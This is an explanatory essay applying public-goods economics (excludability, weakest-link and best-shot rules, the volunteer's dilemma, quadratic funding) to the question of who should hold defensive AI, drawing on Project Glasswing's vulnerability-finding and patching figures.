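# Excludable and public-good defenses, and who should hold defensive AI

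## What makes a defense excludable, and why does it matter for who holds the AI?

A defense is excludable if its owner can, at reasonable cost, keep other people from benefiting from it. Economists use excludability and a second property, rivalry, to distinguish goods that markets supply well from those they tend to undersupply. This distinction now matters for AI policy because the best AI systems find software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and governments and companies disagree about who should have them. Defensive AI means a system that people use to find, prevent, detect or repair harm from attacks, accidents or pathogens. A holder is anyone who can direct such a system, not someone who only receives its output. Holding is concentrated when a few companies, states or vetted organizations have the most capable systems, and diffused when many organizations and individuals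 have them, through general release or open weights (model files that anyone may download and run).

Two cases show the difference. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, open-source code that many products use to encode and decode video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched an early-access program for selected organizations, automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported the flaw, and FFmpeg's maintainers patched it. Anyone who takes a current version of FFmpeg now gets the repair, including people with no connection to Anthropic.

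The other case is a hospital that buys security software for its own computers. The software monitors them for signs of intrusion and disconnects any that look infected. It does not protect a clinic across the street that did not buy it.

### Rival and excludable goods

A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a grain of rice, which Bob and Sally cannot both eat, and a Bruckner symphony, which both can enjoy. The economist Paul Samuelson built his 1954 definition of a "collective consumption good" on the absence of rivalry. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which a group can share among its members while shutting out everyone else. The textbook habit of applying both tests at once came later. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale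 for public goods*, credits it to Richard Musgrave, who first used the two-part definition in 1969 and published the familiar four-way table with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. With a defensive example in each cell, the table looks like this:

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a firewall appliance guarding one hospital's network | Club good: a fix that a vendor sends only to subscribers |
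| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool good: the hours that volunteer maintainers have for reading bug reports | Public good: a fix published in an open-source library |

The common-pool cell is the least obvious. Open-source maintainers' time belongs there because anyone can send them a report, and each report takes time they could have spent on another. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model that finds many flaws just shifts work onto maintainers, and adds that outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening if only a small circle can run the model.

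In *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, Rosenzweig filled in the same table for computer security and classed firewalls and intrusion-detection systems as private goods, along with shoes and automobiles. That is right for a physical box but doubtful for software, because duplicating information costs almost nothing, as Anderson (2020) points out in *Economics*. The vendor can sell the hospital's program to the clinic without taking anything from the hospital, which makes the program a club good. The hardware it runs on and the attention of the analyst who reads its alerts are rival.

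Buchanan gave the two extremes an exact form in a 1968 chapter, *Which Goods Should Be Public?*. Let X be the total amount of a good available to a group of n people, and x₁, x₂, … xₙ the amounts available to each of them. For a purely private good the individual amounts add up to the total:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X

A thousand respirators therefore protect at most a thousand wearers at a time. For a purely public good each person has the whole of it:

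x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X

Most goods fall somewhere between purely private and purely public, and two of Buchanan's examples are defenses. A fire extinguisher in one house somewhat lowers the risk of fire damage next door, but not three miles away. An inoculation protects the person who gets it and slightly protects anyone they might have infected.

Law and technology can change whether a good is excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts were once available to anyone with a receiver, until digital technology made it practical to exclude people who had not paid. Buchanan's example is hunting land, which is open to everyone if the law does not let landowners prosecute poachers. A developer who writes a software patch can likewise post it on a public server or send the same code only to paying customers.

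### The model, the product and the protection

In defensive AI, the model, its output, and the protection that results once someone uses that output can each be excludable to a different degree, though the three are easy to confuse.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can easily exclude people, because it decides whose requests the system will answer. Since October 2026 Anthropic has sorted qualifying security professionals into three tiers of access to its models' more advanced cyber capabilities. The weights are non-rival, since a copy takes nothing away from the original, but running them uses scarce computing power. For participants in its program who had used up their free credits, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. A closed model is thus roughly a club good with usage fees.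 A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to exclude users, because nobody can recall the copies.

The products, such as patches, alerts and vaccine designs, are all information. Whoever has a patch can keep it secret, but once it is public, they can't practically exclude anyone from using it without a patent or a license. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from each actual engine, which is excludable and rival. A vaccine's design differs from a dose in the same way.

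Protection, finally, exists on a particular server or in a particular body. Buchanan wrote that one way to define a purely public good is that distributing it costs nothing. The FFmpeg patch file nearly meets that definition, but the protection it provides does not, because someone has to install the new version on each machine, and the code may sit deep inside a product whose owner does not know it is there. An excludable model thus produced a non-excludable patch, which provides protection one machine at a time. In the hospital's case, the program and the protection are both excludable, whatever model the vendor used to build the program. A vaccine's design could be free to everyone while doses remained scarce for years.

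The same model can support both excludable and public-good defenses. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to outside organizations so that they could scan their own code and open-source code, and it expected them to use the model to secure endpoints, meaning the laptops, servers and other devices on a network. An engineer with access could fix an open-source video library, which helps anyone who uses it, and then scan the company's private billing system, which helps the company and perhaps its customers. Whether "defensive AI" is a public good therefore depends on the product and how it is used.

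The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo made a similar point about cybersecurity as a whole in 2019, dividing it into robustness (systems that keep working when something goes wrong), resilience (spotting threats) and response. Taddeo considers robustness a club good at present, because the expense of sound engineering excludes some people, but argues that societies should treat it as a public good and share its costs, as they do for streetlights. Taddeo rejects that treatment for resilience and response, because spotting threats can mean scanning people's emails and recording how they move a mouse, and hitting back at attackers can escalate a conflict. These policy reasons have little to do with whether the good is rival or excludable, so even placing a tool correctly in the table does not settle who ought to have it.

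### The simple argument

The argument for limiting defensive AI to a few holders is that the skill that finds flaws to repair also finds flaws to exploit, so every additional holder is a possible attacker or source of a leak. But having few holders concentrates power and leaves other defenders dependent on whoever controls access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. Governments can also cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that in June 2026 a US order requiring export licenses led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and that businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning.

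The distinction between public-good and excludable defenses seems to help decide who should hold defensive AI. A few holders are enough if protection spreads by itself, because they can find the flaws and everyone gets the fixes, without anyone else needing a dangerous tool. But if protection stays with the holder, everyone needs the AI to avoid being left exposed. On this argument, holding should be concentrated or diffused depending on which kind of defense the AI mostly produces.

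The case for letting only a few hold the AI assumes that they will choose to produce the defense, that they will release it to everyone, and that people will install it. The case for letting everyone hold it assumes that a private defense benefits only its owner. All four assumptions are empirical, and whether each is true can vary by setting.

**Production.** Goods that benefit everyone may not get produced, because nobody has to pay for them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a public good costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But a person who pays alone loses 50, and each would rather the other paid. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Musgrave noted in a 1939 footnote that when many people fund a service, one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing the supply. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying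 Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, find the same pattern in computer security, where those who pay for an improvement cannot capture all of its benefits and so invest too little. Anthropic did search FFmpeg, but a holder of the AI that is able to search the next library may have no reason to.

Threat information or a software fix becomes non-excludable only when it is published. Rosenzweig uses threat information as his example of a public good in computer security, but he says everyone can use it "when it is made available." A company that runs FFmpeg on its own servers could fix its own copy and keep the fix secret, or sell it.

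Publishing a fix makes it available to every user but doesn't install it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the flaws that software companies disclosed after getting early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk notes that the findings cover disclosure and repair by vendors, and don't establish how secure the software in use has become, because a vendor's fix doesn't show whether or when users installed the patch.

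**No effect on others.** Economists would expect this premise to fail fairly often. People acquire Buchanan's fire extinguisher and inoculation for private reasons, but both also help others. An effect of one party's defense on others, good or bad, is called a spillover. In computing, lacking a defense can also affect others. Anderson compares insecure machines to air pollution, since the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. RSIS's *Is Cybersecurity a Public or Private Good?* (2023) cites the Mirai attacks of 2016, in which attackers used poorly secured household and office devices to take down popular streaming services. Better security on those devices would have counted as a private defense in the table, but the streaming services and their viewers might well have benefited most.

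The argument that "everyone needs to hold it" also uses "it" to mean both the protection and the model. The hospital needs protection on its own machines, but it may not need to hold the model. A vendor could run the model and send the hospital only alerts and updates, an arrangement known as output-only access. The hospital would then have an excludable defense without holding defensive AI, but it would depend on the vendor for continued updates.

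## In theory, when can a few defenders protect everyone?

Whether a few capable defenders are enough depends on how separate efforts combine. A team that finds a flaw in a shared library has found it for everyone who uses the library. But maintaining one laptop carefully does little for an office network if an intruder can get in through another. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three rules for how efforts combine, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems, using a city's walls as an illustration.

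In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount of the good everyone gets. The other two rules replace the minimum with the sum or the maximum.

| Rule | Protection for everyone | City wall | Defensive example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, stronger with each builder's work | Reviewing a large body of open-source code |
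| Best shot | X = max xᵢ | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Finding one flaw in a shared library |
| Weakest link | X = min xᵢ | One wall of uneven height, no better than its lowest point | Securing a network that an intruder can cross from any one machine |

Most real defenses mix these rules. Finding the FFmpeg flaw took one successful search, but searching all open-source code is closer to a sum, because a team reading one library is not reading another. Installation follows the weakest-link rule only where machines depend on one another. On unconnected machines, each owner who installs a fix protects only that owner. Sandler (2006) shows that the choice of rule can lead to very different policies on alliances, counterterrorism and the spread of weapons.

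Varian's model has two people who each decide how much effort to make. Person i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, for an expected payoff of

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here F is the sum, maximum or minimum of the two efforts, and P is the probability that the system works. Each person has a level of effort beyond which more isn't worth the cost to them, and that level is higher for the person with the higher ratio of value to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ. Under the sum rule, that person works up to their own level. The other then has no reason to add anything and free-rides, enjoying the protection without contributing. Varian reaches the same result for the best-shot (maximum) rule. Under the weakest-link (minimum) rule, the person with the lower ratio sets the level for both, since nobody gains by building their stretch of wall higher than the lowest stretch.

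Free riding should therefore be most common when a few defenders could protect everyone. In a weakest-link group, people who slack off lower their own protection along with everyone else's, so they have less to gain from doing so. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who took turns contributing. Free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, which strongly supported the theory.

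### Ten teams and ten machines

Suppose ten teams search the same code, and each has a 0.3 chance of finding a particular flaw. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.97. On these figures, many mediocre teams can replace one excellent team, but it takes at least seven of them to do better than a single team with a 0.9 chance.

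Under a strict reading of the best-shot rule, the ten teams' joint chance would be only that of the best team, which is 0.3. Their joint chance is higher than that because one team may notice what another overlooked. If all ten run the same model in the same way and miss the same flaws, it falls back to 0.3.

Even partial overlap greatly reduces what the teams can find together. Suppose the model cannot recognize half of all flaws, and each team has a 0.6 chance of finding any one of the rest. Each team still finds 30 percent of flaws overall, but ten teams, or even a thousand, cannot find more than 50 percent together, which is far less than the single strong team finds.

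The five million automated runs that missed the FFmpeg flaw show how badly repeated attempts can overlap. If each run had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exposing the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was below 1 percent. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) similarly warn managers that replicated databases and standby servers should most likely not count as independent resources. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, describes the same weakness in dominant software platforms. Ransomware attacks surged against organizations that all ran one vulnerable Windows file-sharing protocol, and Moore thinks more varied software might have made such attacks less pervasive.

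For a best-shot defense, the number of independently built models can matter more than the number of people with access. Suppose ten teams share three unrelated models, each with a 0.3 chance of finding a given flaw, and teams with the same model find the same flaws. The chance that at least one team finds the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. An early-access program that gives one company's model to hundreds of organizations brings in engineers who know their own code and will point the model at different places, but it does not remove the model's own blind spots.

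In the weakest-link case, an intruder who enters one machine on a network can reach the rest. Suppose a network has ten machines, each safe with probability 0.9. If the risks are independent, all ten are safe with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Making one machine perfectly safe raises this only to 0.39, so a defender who secures only their own machine does little for the network. Raising every machine to 0.99 brings it to 0.90. The protection therefore has to reach every machine, but, as in the hospital's case, the owners need not run the AI themselves.

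Shared flaws have the opposite effect here. If the ten machines run identical software and are either all safe or all exposed, the chance that all are safe rises from 0.35 to 0.9. Uniformity does little harm to a linked network, because one breach already exposes everything, but for ten unconnected businesses it turns scattered losses into simultaneous ones.

Varian finds that when effort is harder for some members than for others, groups become more reliable as they grow under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. Each new member might find effort very easy, which raises the total, or very hard, which lowers the minimum. If all members are identical, group size has neither effect, and a weakest-link group of any size can settle on the level of effort that is best for the group as a whole.

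### Who pays for the fix

A defender that can make a fix may have no reason to pay for it. Suppose a fix to a widely used library costs 400 and spares each of 100 firms a loss of 50. The fix would save the firms 5,000 in total, but a firm that paid for it alone would end up 350 worse off, so none does. If one of the firms instead stood to lose 500, it would pay the 400 and come out 100 ahead, and the other 99 firms would get the fix free.

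Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, found this pattern in military alliances. In their example, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis can buy defense at the same price, but Big Atlantis values it more. If a country's demand for defense does not depend on how much it has already spent, Big Atlantis buys as much as it would alone, and Little Atlantis buys none. They compared this prediction with 1964 figures for 14 NATO members, among which the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defense and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across the 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defense was 0.49, which was statistically significant, though there were many exceptions.

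Portugal had the second-smallest economy in the alliance but spent the second-largest share of it on defense. Olson and Zeckhauser cite its campaign against the independence movement in Angola as military spending that served a national goal and may also have strengthened the alliance. Private benefits like these reduce the undersupply of a shared defense. A company that repairs an open-source library because its own product depends on it is in a similar position.

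A large contributor still does less than would be best for the group. Suppose a more thorough repair of the library would cost another 600, spare the large firm a further loss of 300, and spare each of the other 99 firms a further 30. The repair would save the group 3,270 in losses, but the large firm considers only its own 300, which is less than the cost, and declines. It also can't easily bargain for help. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a large ally's threat to withhold its contribution is weak, because the large ally would suffer most from carrying it out. The order of decisions can also matter. In Varian's model, if the party with more to gain moves first, it may commit to doing nothing and leave the work to the other party, which will do less of it.

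How serious this is depends on whether any one party has enough at stake to justify paying the full cost. Dourado argues in *Is there a cybersecurity market failure?* that a side effect on other people does not by itself show that a market has failed. The first fix supports that view, because it got made even though 99 firms paid nothing. The thorough repair supports Dykstra and Yurcik, who consider government coordination economically necessary. Both views can be right about different flaws in the same library.

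*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that a small transfer of wealth among people who already contribute to a public good does not change the total amount provided. Suppose two companies give 30 and 20 to a fund for open-source security, and a tax then moves 10 from the first company to the second. If the first cuts its gift to 20 and the second raises its own to 30, the fund still has 50, and each company has as much left for itself as before. Neither wants to change its gift again, so this is the new equilibrium.

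A transfer does make a difference if it changes who contributes. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) reviews several such results, including one by James Andreoni in which only the richest person contributes when the group is large. In another, by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, two people who contribute nothing each give $1 to a contributor, who then contributes more. If the increase is worth more than $1 to each of the two, all three people are better off, even though wealth is now less equal.

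### Stakes and capability

These results favor concentrating money, or relying on someone who already has a lot to lose, which is different from concentrating capability. Suppose a hospital group would lose 500 if a shared system failed and has to pay 100 for each unit of effort to secure it. An AI company would lose only 10 but can do the same work for 5. The hospital group's ratio of value to cost is 5 and the company's is 2, so in Varian's model the hospital group does all the work and the company free-rides, although the company could have done it for a twentieth of the cost. Varian describes this as the "wrong" agent making the effort.

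Best-shot defense supports concentrated holding only if the capable party also has a large stake or can be given one. A contract could provide that stake. The hospital group could hire the company at any price between 5 and 100 per unit, and both would gain. Liability could also provide it. For the sum rule, Varian shows that the fine should fall on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply and should equal the losses that failure causes everyone else. If the company faced a fine of 500, its stake would rise to 510 and it would have by far the stronger reason to act.

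Varian argues that putting all the liability on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply is correct only in rather special circumstances. He also warns that paying the damages to victims could attract many plaintiffs, each seeking as much as possible. Under the weakest-link rule, making one party pay for every failure does not work in general, because everyone has to make an effort. A court would instead set a standard of care, and whoever fell below it would pay.

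### When AI makes the fix cheap

AI could make the fix cheap enough to be worth buying even for ordinary firms, which have less to lose. In the example of 100 firms that each lose 50, suppose AI cut the cost of the fix from 400 to 40. Any one firm would then pay if it were certain that no other firm would, but each would prefer that another firm paid.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes this kind of situation, in which one volunteer can provide a good for everyone and everyone loses if nobody volunteers. The paper connects it with "diffusion of responsibility", which psychologists have used to explain why bystanders in an emergency may all fail to help. For each firm, the game has a stable outcome in which that firm pays and the other 99 do not. Identical firms have no obvious way to settle on one of these outcomes without talking to each other.

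In one more equilibrium, all the firms behave alike and leave the decision to chance. Let b be the benefit to each firm, c the cost of the fix, n the number of firms, and q the probability that a firm holds back. A firm that acts gets b − c for certain. A firm that holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too, so it expects b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Firms are willing to randomize only if the two are equally good:

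b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Diekmann (1993) gives the same expression with other letters. The chance that all n firms hold back is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

At a cost of 40, the chance that nobody acts is about 0.80, even though the fix is worth 5,000 to the group. Each firm acts only about 0.2 percent of the time and is better off by 10 on average, no more than it would gain by paying the 40 itself. If AI cuts the cost to 4, the chance that nobody acts drops to about 0.08.

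Adding more firms makes failure more likely, as *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* also notes. With two firms and a cost of 40, nobody acts 64 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for 100 firms. The risk levels off at c/b as more firms join, and in a large group only a lower cost or better coordination can bring it below that level.

The formula lets us compare giving the AI to one firm with giving it to all of them. Suppose only one firm has the AI and can make the fix for 4, while the others would still have to pay 400. If the holder stands to lose 50, it always acts, because it knows that nobody else will. Giving the AI to all 100 firms would introduce an 8 percent chance that nobody makes the fix. But if the sole holder stands to lose only 3, less than the price of the fix, it never acts, and giving everyone the AI raises the chance of a fix from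 zero to 92 percent.

The symmetric equilibrium probably exaggerates the problem in practice. It assumes that firms decide once, at the same time, and without knowing each other's plans. Diekmann found that the game has a definitive rational answer only when the players can communicate freely. Software engineers can communicate, and a public list of who is working on which flaw might be enough to coordinate them.

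Other assumptions change the effect of group size. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) assumes people are somewhat averse to unknown odds and finds that a large enough group always provides the good, because some members always volunteer. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that volunteering becomes less burdensome as more people volunteer. If the burden is small enough to begin with, a larger group can then be more likely to succeed. None of these models measures the fixes that firms actually make.

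Cheaper AI may also help attackers. In another version of Varian's model, the chance that a system works depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the side with the lower ratio of cost to value has the advantage. If the defender has the advantage, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacks continue.

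Suppose a unit of effort costs either side 40, and an attacker would gain 1,000 from breaking into the library's users. The attacker's ratio of cost to stake is 0.04. A single firm with 50 at stake has a ratio of 0.8, but 100 such firms acting together have a ratio of 0.008. An AI that cuts both sides' costs tenfold changes none of these comparisons. Even if only defenders had the AI, a firm acting alone would still be at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.08. In this example, pooling the defenders' stakes accomplishes more than denying the AI to attackers. Brundage describes the underlying imbalance for open-source code in *Operation Patchlight*: one ransomware attack can earn the attackers millions, while the gains from better security are spread thinly over many users.

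### Paying with many small contributions

Brundage's remedy is $2.4 billion in public money over three years, with $1.4 billion to find and fix flaws in open-source code and $1 billion to provide AI tools to the people who defend critical infrastructure. Brundage also asks AI companies to give maintainers of important open-source projects early access at little or no cost. A government that pays for these repairs has to decide which projects to fund.

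Quadratic funding leaves more of that decision to the users. People contribute to the projects they value, and a common pool tops up each project according to a formula. If gᵢ is the contribution from person i, the project receives

F = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

The pool pays the difference between F and the sum of the contributions. For example, the original fix cost 400. If each of the 100 firms gives 0.04, the square root of each contribution is 0.2, the roots add up to 20, and 20 squared is 400. The firms pay 4 in total, and the pool pays the remaining 396.

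The square roots are meant to correct each firm's incentive. At these amounts, a small increase in one firm's contribution raises the project's funding by about 100 times as much. The firm therefore pays only a hundredth of the cost of any extra protection, and as one of 100 equal beneficiaries it also receives a hundredth of the benefit. It gains from contributing more if the benefit to the whole group exceeds the full cost. Free riding also becomes unattractive, because a firm that withdrew its 0.04 would reduce the total to about 392, too little for the fix, and would risk losing 50.

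Someone still has to supply 99 percent of the money, and the firms still have to coordinate to some extent, because a firm that contributes alone gets no matching and would have to pay the whole 400. The formula also depends on knowing contributors' real identities. A person who splits a contribution of 4 into 0.04 under each of 100 false names directs 400 to a project instead of 4.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has worked on quadratic funding and favors mechanisms of this kind for defensive technology, partly because central planners may abuse their control over the money. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) also accepts the common criticism that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign for support, and end-user applications do better than the obscure components they rely on. That is a serious drawback for software security,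 since an obscure library can be the one that most needs repair.

In deep funding, a newer proposal from Buterin, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models extend those answers to a whole network of dependencies, and the final allocation uses whichever combination of models best fits the jurors' answers. A component that few users have heard of can then receive credit.

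### Shared protection and private substitutes

Firms that don't want to pay for shared protection may buy something else. Grossklags and colleagues distinguish protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller. A firewall is protection and a backup is self-insurance. In their games the benefits of protection are shared, but each player's self-insurance helps only that player. The expected payoff to a player is

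M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − ke − rs

where M is what the player starts with, p is the chance of an attack and L the loss it would cause. The player chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, each between 0 and 1, at unit costs k and r. H is the protection that results from everyone's choices, calculated as an average, a minimum or a maximum.

Suppose 100 firms each have an expected loss of 50 and can buy full protection for 20 or full backups for 30. When H is the average, the group does best if every firm buys protection. But one firm's protection raises the average by only a hundredth, so that firm would spend 20 to reduce its own expected loss by 0.5. Backups would cost it 30 and save it the full 50. Every firm therefore buys backups, and the group spends 3,000 instead of the 2,000 that protection for every firm would have cost.

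When H is the minimum, firms will match each other's protection only while the lowest level meets a threshold, which is two-thirds at these prices. If even one firm falls below it, the others do better by giving up on protection and buying backups. Grossklags and colleagues write that in a large group the slightest rumor of one defection can make the arrangement collapse.

When H is the maximum, the best plan is for one firm to protect itself fully and for everyone else to rely on it, with no backups. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that this game has no stable outcome with protection, because the others all free-ride as soon as one firm secures itself. That seems too strong. A firm that pays 20 for protection would do worse by switching to backups at 30 or by risking the loss of 50, and the others are already protected for free, so nobody gains by changing. The firms still have to agree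 on which of them pays, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. Grossklags and colleagues find that, of these three games, a central planner would help most in this one, best shot.

They also add a game in which the attacker strikes only the least protected player. Each player needs to be only slightly safer than that one, so they compete to stay just ahead of one another, and in almost all settings they spend more on protection than is best for the group. A planner would leave one machine exposed as a decoy and let the others spend almost nothing. People can therefore buy too much protection when it mainly diverts attackers to someone else.

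Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs of the Provision*, draws the same contrast for security spending in general. Uncoordinated buyers may spend too much on private security goods such as locks and safes, and too little on shared ones such as information about threats. Kobayashi suggests that producing enough shared security may require collective organizations, and that these organizations should protect the information they produce. Excluding outsiders would give members a reason to pay, but it would also turn a potential public good into a club good.

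## Do flaws found by a few holders get fixed for everyone?

One holder found the FFmpeg flaw and everyone got the repair, as the case for concentrated holding assumes. The best test so far of how often that happens is Project Glasswing, the early-access program that Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. It began with about 50 organizations, and the company invited about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

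These partners mostly search software that they build or maintain themselves. Anthropic has also run its models on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes counts of what happened to the findings. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only this open-source part, since partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly.

Fixing a suspected flaw in open-source code takes work from several people. Someone reproduces the flaw to show that it is real, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a report. If the project's maintainers agree, they design a patch and release it upstream, in the original public project from which other people take the code. Users must then install it. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw private for 90 days or, if a patch comes out within that time, until about 45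 days after the patch.

### The count on May 22

By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 of those as high or critical, which is 62 percent of the flaws they assessed. If the same share held for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

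Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, but not all of these are among the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked for reports straight away, without the outside check, and Anthropic had sent them 1,129 flaws of all severities. The model rated 175 of these high or critical, so up to 175 of the 530 may be flaws that nobody had assessed before Anthropic sent them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws. Adding the 355 or more reported flaws that people had assessed gives at least 1,182. This is more than 1,094, probably because assessors raised the severity of some flaws that the model had rated lower.

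Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14 percent. Across all severities, the share was about 6 percent. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, recorded 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many of the reports were still inside the 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those fixes itself and probably misses some. It also conceded that Mythos Preview was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem."

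### After the 90 days

Later counts test the first of those reasons. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws.

| Stage | High or critical, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | not given | 6,376 |
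| Judged real | 1,587 | not given | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The early date of the May count explains only part of the gap between flaws reported and flaws patched. By late August, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 61 percent of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November. The exact share is uncertain because some of the 1,596 were probably duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting, and Anthropic may still be missing some unannounced fixes.

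Patching sped up. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, even as the number of reports more than tripled. But the list of suspected flaws grew by almost 15,000 over the same period, or 28 for each additional patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls that a staggering failure. The company, which sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, took its figure from the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The 629 include those 217 and every other reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, so 629 is the better measure of whether the public got a repair. The ledger count has barely changed, though, since September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to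 Trickle In*, found 202 entries marked fixed.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. That inference is weak, because attackers have less chance to exploit a flaw, however dangerous, if maintainers repair it before attackers learn of it.

Outsiders can't determine how serious the unfixed flaws are. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the published one. Until then, readers see little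 more than a date, a status and a severity rating.

### Where the work piles up

Finding flaws is close to a best-shot task, because one holder with a strong model can do it. Checking tens of thousands of suspected flaws takes the combined hours of many people. Repairs depend on each project's own maintainers, because only they can accept a patch, so spare time in one project doesn't help another.

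The first backlog is at Anthropic. By November, people had assessed 17 percent of the suspected flaws and judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers as checked reports. Maintainers already knew about some of the others or were unlikely to fix them. Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many more.

The second queue is in the maintainers' inboxes, and it was already long when Glasswing began. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that volunteers were receiving floods of AI-written reports, many of them vague or wrong. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly so that they could design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's November total comes to about 7.5 reports per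 project. At two weeks each, a team that handled them one after another would need 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90-day window, and other parties send reports too.

Maintainers can spend hours checking reports that turn out to be wrong or minor. In May, Cornelißen recounts, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. After hours of checking, only one held up as a vulnerability, and it was of low severity. Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports by early November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 whose results Stenberg had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still needed assessment. Since October 26, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly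 because of the total volume from all sources. If such a report is correct, everyone can read about the flaw before a fix exists.

Those results measure something different from Anthropic's figure that 94 percent of assessed findings are real, which is why the two seem to conflict. The security firms check whether a fault exists, and they count known faults and ones the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers also need to know whether an attacker could use the fault, given how people run the program, so a report can pass a technical check and still waste their time. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* wrote that other AI-generated reports are usually right that there is a bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project."

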